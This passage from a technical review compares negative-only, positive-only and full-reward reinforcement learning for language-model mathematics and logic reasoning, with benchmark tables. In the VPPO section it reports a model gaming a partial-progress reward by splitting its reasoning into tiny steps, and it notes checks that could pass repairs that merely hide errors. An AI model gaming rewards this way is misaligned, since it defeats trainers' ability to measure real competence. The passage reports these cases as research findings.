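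*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities fall sharply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are right, so displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

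Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related effect in GRPO. They say that lazy likelihood displacement occurs for a right answer y⁺ when

log π_after(y⁺) < log π_before(y⁺) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. The definition therefore covers right answers that barely gain probability as well as those that lose it.

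To measure how penalizing wrong answers affects right ones, researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Many right answers gained very little, and in one model a large share lost probability. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains were often several times larger. But on some questions, the right answers gained more with the penalties than without them.

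The questions with the smallest gains usually had wrong answers that were almost right, or that were right but in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues explain this by comparing each token of a wrong answer with each token of a right one. For a token the model wrote, let e be the vector with 1 for that token and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities, and let h be the hidden state. Through the weights that turn hidden states into logits, penalising a token in the wrong answer changes the log-probability of a token in the right answer in proportion to

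−(e_right · e_wrong) × (h_right · h_wrong)

Suppose the two hidden states are identical, their dot product is 1, and the model is choosing between two tokens:

| Penalised token | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|
| Shared token with probability 0.99 | −0.0002 |
| Shared token with probability 0.6 | −0.32 |
| Wrong token with probability 0.4, where the right one has 0.6 | +0.48 |

Penalizing wrong answers helps where they differ from right ones and does the most harm at shared steps the model was unsure about. It hardly affects shared wording that the model was nearly certain to write. It can also harm steps worded differently from the penalized ones, because their hidden states may still be similar.

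### Reducing the penalty on shared steps

Deng and colleagues' remedy, Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of the group's right answers. It adds up the token's effects on every token of every right answer and reduces the penalty if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is based on the right answers' effects on one another.

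One example question asks how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 off its list of odd numbers, so it answers 8 instead of 9. Many of the tokens NTHR protects are words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

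| Model | No training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Math 1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| 3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are small. The largest, an increase in the 3B model's average score, depends entirely on five more correct answers on AMC, a 40-problem test. The model's scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell.

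Removing all penalties usually raises the probability of the sampled right answers faster, but that doesn't guarantee a better model. In the Math 1.5B run, removing them lowered the average to 39.8, below plain GRPO.

NTHR needs at least one right answer in the group to compare with, so it can't be used when every attempt fails. A negative-only method could use the right answer to decide which penalties to reduce, without rewarding it.

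The same effect may cause a training run to collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer's search. The probability of the first search then fell quickly, even though GRPO was also rewarding right answers. As tokens become less likely, penalties on them produce larger gradients, which further lower the probability of related right answers. All four models in the study collapsed within 300 steps.

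Their fix adds a term to the training loss whenever a search or reply in a non-penalised answer becomes less likely overall. The term applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. With it, the runs stayed stable. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.35 for the best GRPO checkpoint that earlier researchers had saved before collapse. Because the term protects right answers, the method goes beyond negative-only training.

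### Weighting tokens by how likely they were

A simpler approach uses only the model's own probabilities. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of the most or least likely 20% of tokens in an answer by 0.2 or 5. Changing the share of tokens to 5%, 10% or 50% altered the speed of the effects on entropy described earlier, but not their direction.

Their method, A3PO, puts extra weight on the two kinds of token that keep entropy high: the most likely 20% in failed answers and the least likely 20% in right ones. At training step s, it multiplies their advantages by

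max(2 − 0.005s, 1)

The extra weight doubles the penalty at first and disappears by step 200. Tang and colleagues phase it out because heavier penalties widened a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. The two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and a large gap can make training collapse.

They built A3PO on DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher clipping limit for rewarded tokens. On Qwen3-8B-Base, they tested its parts separately and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

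| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 48.3 |
| Extra weight on likely tokens in failed answers | 50.8 |
| Extra weight on unlikely tokens in right answers | 50.8 |
| Both, without phasing out | 51.8 |
| Both, phased out (A3PO) | 53.2 |

Across five benchmarks, A3PO beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on three models. The researchers reported whichever checkpoint scored best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods.

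It isn't clear why the heavier penalty on likely tokens helps. A likely token in a failed answer may be a confident mistake or a sound step, and we can't tell which from its probability. Even a doubled penalty has little direct effect on the logits of the most likely tokens. All these runs also rewarded right answers, which could repair some of the damage to shared steps. When Tang and colleagues trained on failures alone, results depended heavily on the starting model.

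### Penalising only after the first mistake

If a trainer knows where an answer first goes wrong, the penalty can start there. In the coat example, the three shared lines would get a weight of 0 and the wrong fourth line a weight of −1. This would still be negative-only training, but someone or something would have to find the first mistake.

VPPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, scores each step of a solution with a process reward model and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. It also gives the steps before the mistake half the reward for a right answer, before subtracting the group average, so it is not negative-only training. *Cliff* (2026) uses a teacher model to find the mistake and also favours the steps before it.

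The model learned to exploit the reward for partial progress by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of its text came before the first error and was rewarded. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error. In three models, VPPO then scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO on average across eight benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also tested SGPO, which uses the position of the first mistake to set a single reward for the whole answer. It did worse than GRPO on both base models, which suggests that the position is more useful for weighting parts of an answer differently.

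*Know When to Stop* (2026) splits a solution wherever the model's intermediate answer changes, so the segments can get different weights without a separate scoring model. A change in the answer may show where the reasoning went wrong, but it won't reveal an error that the model makes early and never revises.

### Turning a failed attempt into a repair

A failed answer can also be a starting point for a better one. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), which puts an earlier attempt back into the prompt, with a note that it may or may not be correct, and asks the model to solve the problem again. The model writes eight new answers, a verifier marks them, and GRPO trains the model on them along with the ordinary rollouts.

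This separates near misses from hopeless attempts without locating the error. In the coat example, the model could keep the first three lines and correct the fourth, so several of its repairs would probably pass. If the model had misunderstood the question, fewer would pass.

CIPO also includes some successful attempts, with an extra penalty if the model turns a right answer into a wrong one. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared CIPO with GRPO, including a GRPO run that generated the same total number of answers per step:

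| Training | Average accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks | Average pass@32, three competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 70.3 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| CIPO, 8 rollouts and 8 repairs | 64.4 | 85.6 |

The extra computation therefore doesn't explain CIPO's advantage, and the failed attempts explain only part of it. Without the extra penalty for spoiling right answers, average accuracy fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

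Ren and colleagues describe CIPO as needing no external signals, but it needs a verifier that can identify a successful repair. It then rewards that repair, so it does not learn from negative examples alone. If a check can reject wrong answers but not confirm right ones, CIPO may reward a repair that leaves the original error in place and only makes it undetectable by the check.

Ren and colleagues also describe SDPO, a method that gives the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message from a program. The model with this feedback in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same model without it, and differences between their token probabilities show which parts of the attempt to change. SDPO needs reliable feedback and a model that can understand it, which they say is often a problem for weaker models.

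## Results against reinforcement learning with full rewards

Most methods that adjust the penalty on failed answers also reward successes, so their results can't isolate the effect of penalties. Zhu and colleagues tested that effect by training the same model with penalties only, with rewards only, and with both.

### The main experiment

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics. They trained it on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. They compared NSR and PSR with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as a baseline. NSR and PSR each learned from fewer answers per batch than GRPO or PPO.

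For testing, they sampled 256 answers to each problem in the MATH test set (5,000 problems) and in two competitions, AIME 2025 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The last column of the table shows the results of their compromise method, which keeps a small reward for correct answers.

| Test | No training | PPO | GRPO | PSR | NSR | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 63.2 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
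| MATH, pass@256 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| AIME, pass@1 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| AIME, pass@256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC, pass@1 | 41.0 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| AMC, pass@256 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

On pass@1, NSR achieved between 93% and 96% of GRPO's improvement on each test without rewarding any right answers. At k = 256, it scored higher than GRPO on all three tests, but by only one problem on AIME (53.3 against 50.0) and one on AMC (100 against 97.5). The MATH result is firmer because the 1.4-point lead there is about 70 problems.

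PSR lost the most variety. On MATH it fell below the untrained model from k = 4, and at k = 256 it solved roughly 285 fewer problems. GRPO fell below the untrained model from k = 16. NSR never fell below the untrained model on any test, although at k = 256 it only matched it on MATH and AMC. So NSR made the model more reliable on MATH without increasing the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

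As in the earlier two-problem example, a model does relatively worse at larger k when its successes are concentrated on some of the problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) shows that this unevenness always lowers pass@k when k is at least 2. Zhu and colleagues' training records fit that explanation. PSR had the largest share of training prompts on which all eight rollouts were right, and NSR had the smallest among the trained models.

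The GRPO runs differed from the NSR and PSR runs in more than their rewards. The GRPO and PPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and normalised advantages, while the NSR and PSR runs used neither. Zhu and colleagues left out the KL penalty because NSR and PSR did better without it. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, so it probably didn't cause GRPO's loss of variety, but it may have slightly lowered GRPO's accuracy on single attempts. NSR and PSR differ only in which answers they train on, so the comparison between them is easier to interpret.

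### Bringing out an ability the model already has

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with two modes. In thinking mode, it reasons at length before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, so the model starts directly on its solution. They trained and tested the model in non-thinking mode, and compared its MATH results with those of the original model in thinking mode.

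| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking mode | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| GRPO, non-thinking mode | 93.9 | 98.2 |
| NSR, non-thinking mode | 94.0 | 98.0 |

According to an unofficial online summary of the final paper by Zhu and colleagues, the untrained model's pass@1 in non-thinking mode was about 80%. NSR therefore nearly closed the gap between the two modes. PSR didn't improve the model and substantially lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC.

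Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that PSR strengthens whatever the model already does most. Suppose 95% of a model's solutions are short and 5% are long, and that 80% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones pass. About 66% of groups of eight then contain no long solution. In those groups, PSR makes the short style more likely by rewarding the solutions that pass, while NSR makes it less likely by penalising those that fail. PSR strongly boosts a long solution when one appears, and averaged over all groups, both methods move the model towards long solutions at the same rate. But under PSR the model can settle on the short style before it has sampled enough long solutions.

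This result provides little evidence about learning new mathematics, since the model could already solve these problems in thinking mode. It does show that penalties alone can bring out an existing ability, though GRPO reached the same level.

The final version of the paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025, adds a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues list it alongside the Qwen models and say that NSR "consistently improves performance over the base model". According to the unofficial summary, however, every method made Llama worse, and NSR did the least damage. The summary is second-hand evidence, but until the conflict is resolved, it's safer to treat the strong results as findings about Qwen models.

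### Penalties alone or penalties weighted more

Weighted-REINFORCE sets the reward for a right answer at a tenth of the penalty for a wrong one. In a group of eight answers with six right, the rewards total +0.6 and the penalties −2. The rewards outweigh the penalties only when the model is right more than about 91% of the time.

This small reward recovered the single-attempt accuracy that NSR had lost. Compared with NSR, it raised pass@1 by 0.9 points on MATH, 0.6 on AIME and 1.1 on AMC, which put it 0.3 points above GRPO on each test. Variety fell only slightly. At k = 256, Weighted-REINFORCE solved about ten fewer MATH problems than NSR, one more AIME problem and one fewer AMC problem. It also avoided the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw in long NSR runs.

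An update in October 2025 added experiments with other reward weights, and the instructions in Zhu and colleagues' code repository recommend 0.1.

To find the best balance between rewards and penalties, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and multiplied the advantages of either the right or the wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, leaving the others unchanged. Larger rewards raised the training score faster but made the answers shorter and less varied. Larger penalties had the opposite effects. The effects depended on the ratio between the two, since doubling the rewards did much the same as halving the penalties. Validation results were best when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

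Halving the rewards in DAPO and cutting them to a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE are closer than they look. DAPO's advantages normally add up to zero within each group, so halving the rewards makes their total half that of the penalties, whatever the success rate. Under Weighted-REINFORCE, the ratio of the totals depends on how often the model succeeds. It is one half when five in six answers are right, and one tenth when half are right. Both studies favour heavier penalties on this model, but they don't agree on a single best amount.

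Tang and colleagues' negative-only run on this model only matched DAPO at pass@32, and they found that training on either kind of answer alone did harm overall. They also counted the short word sequences in each new answer that had never appeared in earlier rollouts. NSR produced the most and PSR the fewest, which shows why penalties might help with variety. This is weak evidence of better exploration, because garbled text also contains many new sequences, and one of their NSR runs ended in garbled text.

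*ResRL*, presented at ICML 2026, still emphasises failures but makes the penalties more selective. It finds the main directions in which the hidden states of right answers vary, then measures how much of each failed token's hidden state lies outside them. The penalty depends on that remainder, so tokens that resemble those in right answers are penalised less. *ResRL* reports beating NSR on mathematics by 9.4% in average accuracy over 16 samples and by 7.0% in pass@128. Because the method improves both accuracy and variety, some of NSR's loss in single-attempt accuracy may come from penalising sound steps. However, ResRL needs right answers to identify those steps.

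The preference for heavier penalties applies to on-policy training. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) finds that when the answers come from an older or different policy, training benefits from putting more weight on rewards than on penalties. The evidence comes from a simple simulated choice problem and from language models trained on reasoning tasks.

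With a reliable verifier, giving negatives more weight is therefore better than training on them alone. Weighted-REINFORCE matches or beats NSR on single attempts and loses almost nothing at large k, so there is little reason to discard the successes. The NSR runs matter mainly because they show how much of the improvement penalties alone can produce, which is most useful to know where nobody can confirm that an answer is right.

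### Positive-only training with extra machinery

Training on positive examples alone also has evidence in its favour. Xiong and colleagues' positive-only baseline came close to GRPO, and Xu and Fang (2026) report better scores than GRPO with a newer method, Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO). Their paper, *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, was first published as *Beyond Negative Rollouts*. Xu and Fang argue that a problem has so many possible wrong answers that penalising a few of them teaches the model little. They also prove that rewarding right answers lowers the logits of wrong ones without any explicit penalty.

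The proof is correct for wrong answers with appreciable probability, but the same effect also lowers the probability of right answers that the model didn't sample, as it did for C in the four-answer example. POPO therefore needs another way to keep answers varied.

Its first change from PSR is to weight each right answer by its share of the total probability of the group's right answers. If two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With long answers, the formula as written gives nearly all the weight to one answer. Suppose two right answers each have 500 tokens, with average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89. The first is about 267 times as likely as the second, so it gets a weight of 0.996, which should make the loss of variety worse.

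The other parts of POPO work against it. An entropy bonus encourages variety. POPO also keeps a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. At each step, the copy's new parameters are a weighted average of 99.9% their previous values and 0.1% the current model's. Instead of a KL penalty, the loss includes a term that rewards the trained model for representing right answers similarly to the slower copy.

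Xu and Fang trained six models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. They measured pass@8 on five tests and averaged the results. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer.

| Model | No training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.0 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
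| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.1 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.5 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.0 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 26.7 | – | – | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | – | 47.8 | – | – | 50.2 |

POPO had a higher average score than GRPO on all six models, including two from outside the Qwen family. The margins depend heavily on the smallest tests, because the average gives AIME, with 30 problems, the same weight as MATH-500, with 500. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO scored 36.67 on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 30.00, a difference of two problems. This difference accounts for 1.3 points of POPO's 1.9-point lead in the average. The two methods tied at 90.8 on MATH-500.

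The scores may also be noisier than the described test method implies. Xu and Fang say they estimated pass@8 from 128 answers per problem, which would not normally give a whole number of solved problems. But every MATH-500 score in their tables corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 500, as expected from a single draw of eight answers per problem.

The ablations, run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, show that rewards alone didn't produce the advantage. Their scores are averages over AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems.

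| Version | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 |
| POPO | 37.3 |
| POPO with equal weights for all right answers | 32.9 |
| POPO without the slow update of the second copy | 30.9 |
| POPO without the similarity term | 31.7 |

Removing any one of these parts put POPO below GRPO. Xu and Fang didn't add the same parts to GRPO, so we can't tell from their experiments whether POPO gained from ignoring failures or from its other features. Another ablation included the wrong rollouts but trained on them as if they were right, which lowered the score to 30.7. This shows that imitating mistakes is harmful, but it doesn't test the effect of penalising them.

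Xu and Fang's results also don't contradict Zhu and colleagues', whose PSR model scored 18.6 at k = 8 on AIME 2025, barely above the untrained model's 17.9, while GRPO scored 24.0 and NSR 24.1. POPO adds enough to plain positive-only training that it may well avoid this weakness. Xu and Fang report only pass@8, so it is unknown whether POPO keeps its lead at k = 1 or k = 256. They also didn't compare POPO with NSR.

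### Choosing between pass@1 and pass@k

A person who asks a chatbot one question and can't check the answer needs a model with high pass@1. GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE have slightly higher pass@1 than NSR on all three tests, while PPO's is higher than NSR's on MATH and AMC but lower on AIME. PSR has the best scores on the two small competition tests, AMC and AIME, but the worst of any trained model on MATH.

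Pass@k matters when something can pick the right answer out of several. For example, a programmer can run many candidate programs against a full set of tests, and a proof checker can reject every invalid proof. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes pass@k as an upper bound on what such selection can achieve. A weak selector may fall far below that bound. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right, but a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer.

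With a good verifier, eight attempts are enough to get most of NSR's advantage over GRPO. On MATH, NSR led by 1.3 points at k = 4 and 1.7 at k = 8, and its lead peaked at 1.8 points at k = 16 and 32.

At very large k, lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem with probability 0.23. Over 30 problems, that makes about seven correct answers without any mathematics. Language models don't guess at random, but a model with more varied outputs will hit more answers by luck. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is valid and the final answer is correct, so extra lucky answers wouldn't help NSR.

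The agreement between neighbouring values of k is also weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers compute the whole curve from the same set of answers, so leads at k = 64, 128 and 256 are close to a single observation. Yang developed a test that accounts for this and applied it to nine public models trained with RLVR. Only one showed a convincing crossover, with a gain over its base model at small k and a loss at large k, and it passed the test only narrowly, before any correction for testing nine models. Limits on answer length can also create, hide or reverse a crossover by cutting off one model's answers more often than the other's. This probably doesn't explain NSR's lead over PSR, because negative-only training tends to produce longer answers, which a limit would cut off more often.

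*The Invisible Leash?* (2025) finds that, across mathematics, logic puzzles, factual questions and programming, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lose access to more correct solutions than they gain, even as their accuracy on single attempts improves.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. It treats training as a change in how often the model uses each strategy, with the same frequencies on every prompt. It proves that when each strategy suits particular prompts, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. For example, suppose algebra solves 70% of problems, geometry solves the other 30%, and the model uses algebra 60% of the time on every problem. Using algebra more often raises pass@1 but lowers the success rate on the problems that need geometry.

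| Use of algebra | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Using algebra more often helps with most problems, but the geometry problems become much harder to solve, even in eight attempts. A model that learned to recognise which problems need geometry could improve on both measures, but the example assumes that the model can't learn this. NSR's results on MATH are compatible with the theorem. Its overall pass@256 stayed at 96.9, but losses on some problems could have offset gains on others.

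There are other ways to keep variety besides dropping the rewards. Dang, Baek and colleagues average the parameters of an early, less confident version of a model with those of a later one, and Zhu and colleagues note that this improved both pass@1 and pass@k after ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler remedy is to raise the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax and so controls how varied the answers are. Zhu and colleagues tested all the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a choice between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into one between about 0.97 and 0.03. If a model's answers have already become less varied, this reduces their variety further. PSR and GRPO might recover some of their lost variety at a higher temperature, but with a somewhat lower pass@1.

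## How much the model must already be able to do

Negative-only training relies on the premise that, once a model's errors become less likely, most of what remains is right. This depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p, and training removes a share r of its errors without changing the proportions among the other answers. The new success rate is

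p / (p + (1 − r)(1 − p))

If training removes half of a model's wrong answers and the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities, a success rate of 40% rises to 57%, but a success rate of 1.5% rises to only 3%. Training would have to remove 98% of the wrong answers to raise the success rate from 1.5% to 43%.

A weak model may also make many different errors. If a puzzle has thousands of possible wrong grids, penalizing one mostly makes the others more likely. Xu and colleagues call negative-only learning "inherently delicate" because it doesn't specify where the removed probability should go.

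### Mathematics and logic puzzles

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested negative-only training on tasks that were hard for the models. Before training, they measured the pass@k of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each test. Based on these scores, they rated Qwen as strong on mathematics and Llama as weak. They rated both models as strong on Operation and Counterfactual, two of the five puzzle types in the KOR-Bench benchmark, and as weak on the other logic tests.

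They then trained each model with DAPO for 300 steps, in separate runs on only its failures (NSR) and only its successes (PSR). The logic runs used easy puzzles from SynLogic, a synthetic collection with 35 types of task.

| Model and test | No training | DAPO | NSR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
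| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 |

On MATH500, NSR gave Qwen 92% of DAPO's improvement. On SynLogic, NSR improved neither model, while PSR gave more than half of DAPO's improvement. So training on negative examples alone fails where the model almost never succeeds, even though ordinary training still works there.

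However, the strong and weak ratings don't fully explain the results. Llama was rated weak at mathematics, yet NSR raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DAPO, and beat PSR. The success rate on the training problems may be a better predictor. Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems in a single attempt, but early in the SynLogic runs the models often failed every puzzle in a batch. Llama's score on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, started higher than its MATH500 score but still fell during NSR training, perhaps because the training puzzles were much harder for it than the test.

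The size of the penalty may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues removed the successes from DAPO's updates and left its other settings unchanged, which suggests that failures kept their group-relative advantages. For a puzzle with a success rate of 1.5%, the expected update from successes would then be about 66 times as large as that from failures. With Zhu and colleagues' fixed rewards and penalties, the two would be equal. The models might therefore have learned more about these puzzles with a fixed penalty, but it would also have added noise from the many groups with no right answer.

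### A control that rewards wrong answers

Wu and colleagues also trained the models in separate versions that rewarded only wrong answers or gave rewards at random.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Right answers rewarded | 71.0 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 57.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 |
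| NSR | 68.7 | 36.9 | 67.2 |

Rewarding wrong answers raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 16.2 points, so an improvement for Qwen on mathematics is weak evidence that the penalties taught it anything about which answers are wrong. Qwen scored 11.7 points higher with NSR than when wrong answers were rewarded, and that difference is a fairer, though rough, estimate of what the penalties taught.

Llama's improvement on MATH500 is better evidence for the value of penalties than its larger improvement on the Operation puzzles. On MATH500, NSR raised Llama's score by 4.4 points, while rewarding wrong answers lowered it by 6.1, so the verifier's marks clearly mattered. On the Operation puzzles, rewarding wrong answers helped Llama more than NSR did, so the improvement from NSR there is no evidence that penalties help.

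It isn't clear why faulty rewards help Qwen. One possible reason is that its answers shift from program code to ordinary language, a change that earlier research had linked to its improvement. Before training, Qwen used code in about 89% of its MATH500 answers, and rewarding wrong answers reduced this to 28%. But random rewards increased the use of code to 94% and still improved accuracy, so this shift can't be the whole explanation.

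Qwen may also have memorised some of MATH500. Given the first 60% of a question, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. A model that has already seen the answers may need little information from training to produce them. Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the main cause, because bad marks also improved both models' scores on the Operation questions, none of which either model could complete word for word.

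### Three base models

Tang and colleagues ran 300 steps of negative-only and positive-only training on three models, with DAPO for comparison. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both kinds of training raised the reward, but less than DAPO did. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, both kinds of training made reasoning worse.

The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had general pretraining but no later training in following instructions or solving problems. Under negative-only training, its reward went up and down without lasting progress, and it eventually wrote garbled text. By the end, its success rate was below 10% on most of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Under positive-only training, the reward fell sharply and then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working them out.

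A lack of ability does not easily explain the distilled model's decline. In Xu and Fang's tests, the same model had an average pass@8 of 60.0 before training, compared with 50.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Since positive-only training harmed it too, the cause may be something the two runs shared. Tang and colleagues divided each batch into 16 smaller ones and updated the model on each in turn, so most updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Zhu and colleagues divided theirs into four. The distilled model could also write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, four times the limit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so each failed answer could contain many more penalised tokens.

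Negative-only training can work on Qwen3-8B-Base after some preparation. Yang and colleagues first taught the model basic mathematics with supervised examples, then compared several methods using fresh answers for every update.

| Training | Average accuracy, six tests | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 45.5 | 68.3 |
| GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| NSR | 54.8 | 70.5 |

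NSR almost matched GRPO's accuracy, which fits the premise that a model needs some ability to start with. However, this run differed from Tang and colleagues' run in more than the preparation, and Yang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run rather than the last. The number of problems solved at least once was also lower with NSR than with GRPO, so NSR did not show the advantage at large k that it had in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

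### How entropy runs out of control

Negative-only training can also work at first and then deteriorate. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline in their long NSR runs and suggest that NSR might serve as a warm-up before ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' NSR run, entropy kept rising and training became unstable.

Random variation in the samples can be enough to start the rise in entropy. Suppose every continuation from some point will fail, and the model gives one token there a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, so the entropy is 0.80 bits. The penalties cancel out on average, because no token is better than another. But a single update with a step of size 1 has a 90% chance of penalising the likely token, which raises the entropy to 0.87 bits, and a 10% chance of penalising a rare one, which lowers it to 0.38 bits. The average after one update is 0.82 bits, slightly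 higher than before.

*STARE* (2026) gives a general formula for changes in entropy under GRPO, in which a token's effect is, to a first approximation, its advantage multiplied by a sensitivity that depends on the token's probability. Penalties on likely tokens tend to raise entropy, and likely tokens make up most of what a model writes.

In ordinary training, rewarding right answers moves probability back to their tokens. *R3L* (2026) argues that when failures dominate and this effect is weak, the probability removed by penalties spreads across the vocabulary and entropy rises steadily. Entropy does not always rise, since penalising a rare token can lower it, but a general rise is consistent with the failed runs.

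*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that GRPO makes every sampled answer less likely, including the right ones, when the gradients of all the sampled answers are similar and the penalised answers have much larger gradients than the rewarded ones. The lost probability goes to answers that the model didn't sample, some of which may be nonsense. Similar gradients could have this effect more easily in NSR, which has no rewards to oppose the penalties.

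Even a small probability of nonsense at each token can spoil a long answer. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, about 10% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one such token. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is 63%. An answer with a nonsense token will probably fail, and the penalty then applies to its sensible tokens too. That moves more probability to unlikely tokens and makes the next batch of answers worse.

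The mismatch between generation and training software, which Tang and colleagues found to grow with heavier penalties, is a further source of instability.

### Keeping entropy within bounds

Low entropy is the more familiar problem in reinforcement learning for language models. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and controls entropy by reweighting them. NSR removes those tokens altogether, so nothing stops entropy from rising too far.

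The simplest remedy is to keep a small reward for success, which was enough to prevent the long-run decline in Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE runs. But when Yu, Chen and colleagues divided GRPO's positive advantages by ten in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), training could still become unstable. They attribute this to confident wrong answers displacing right ones.

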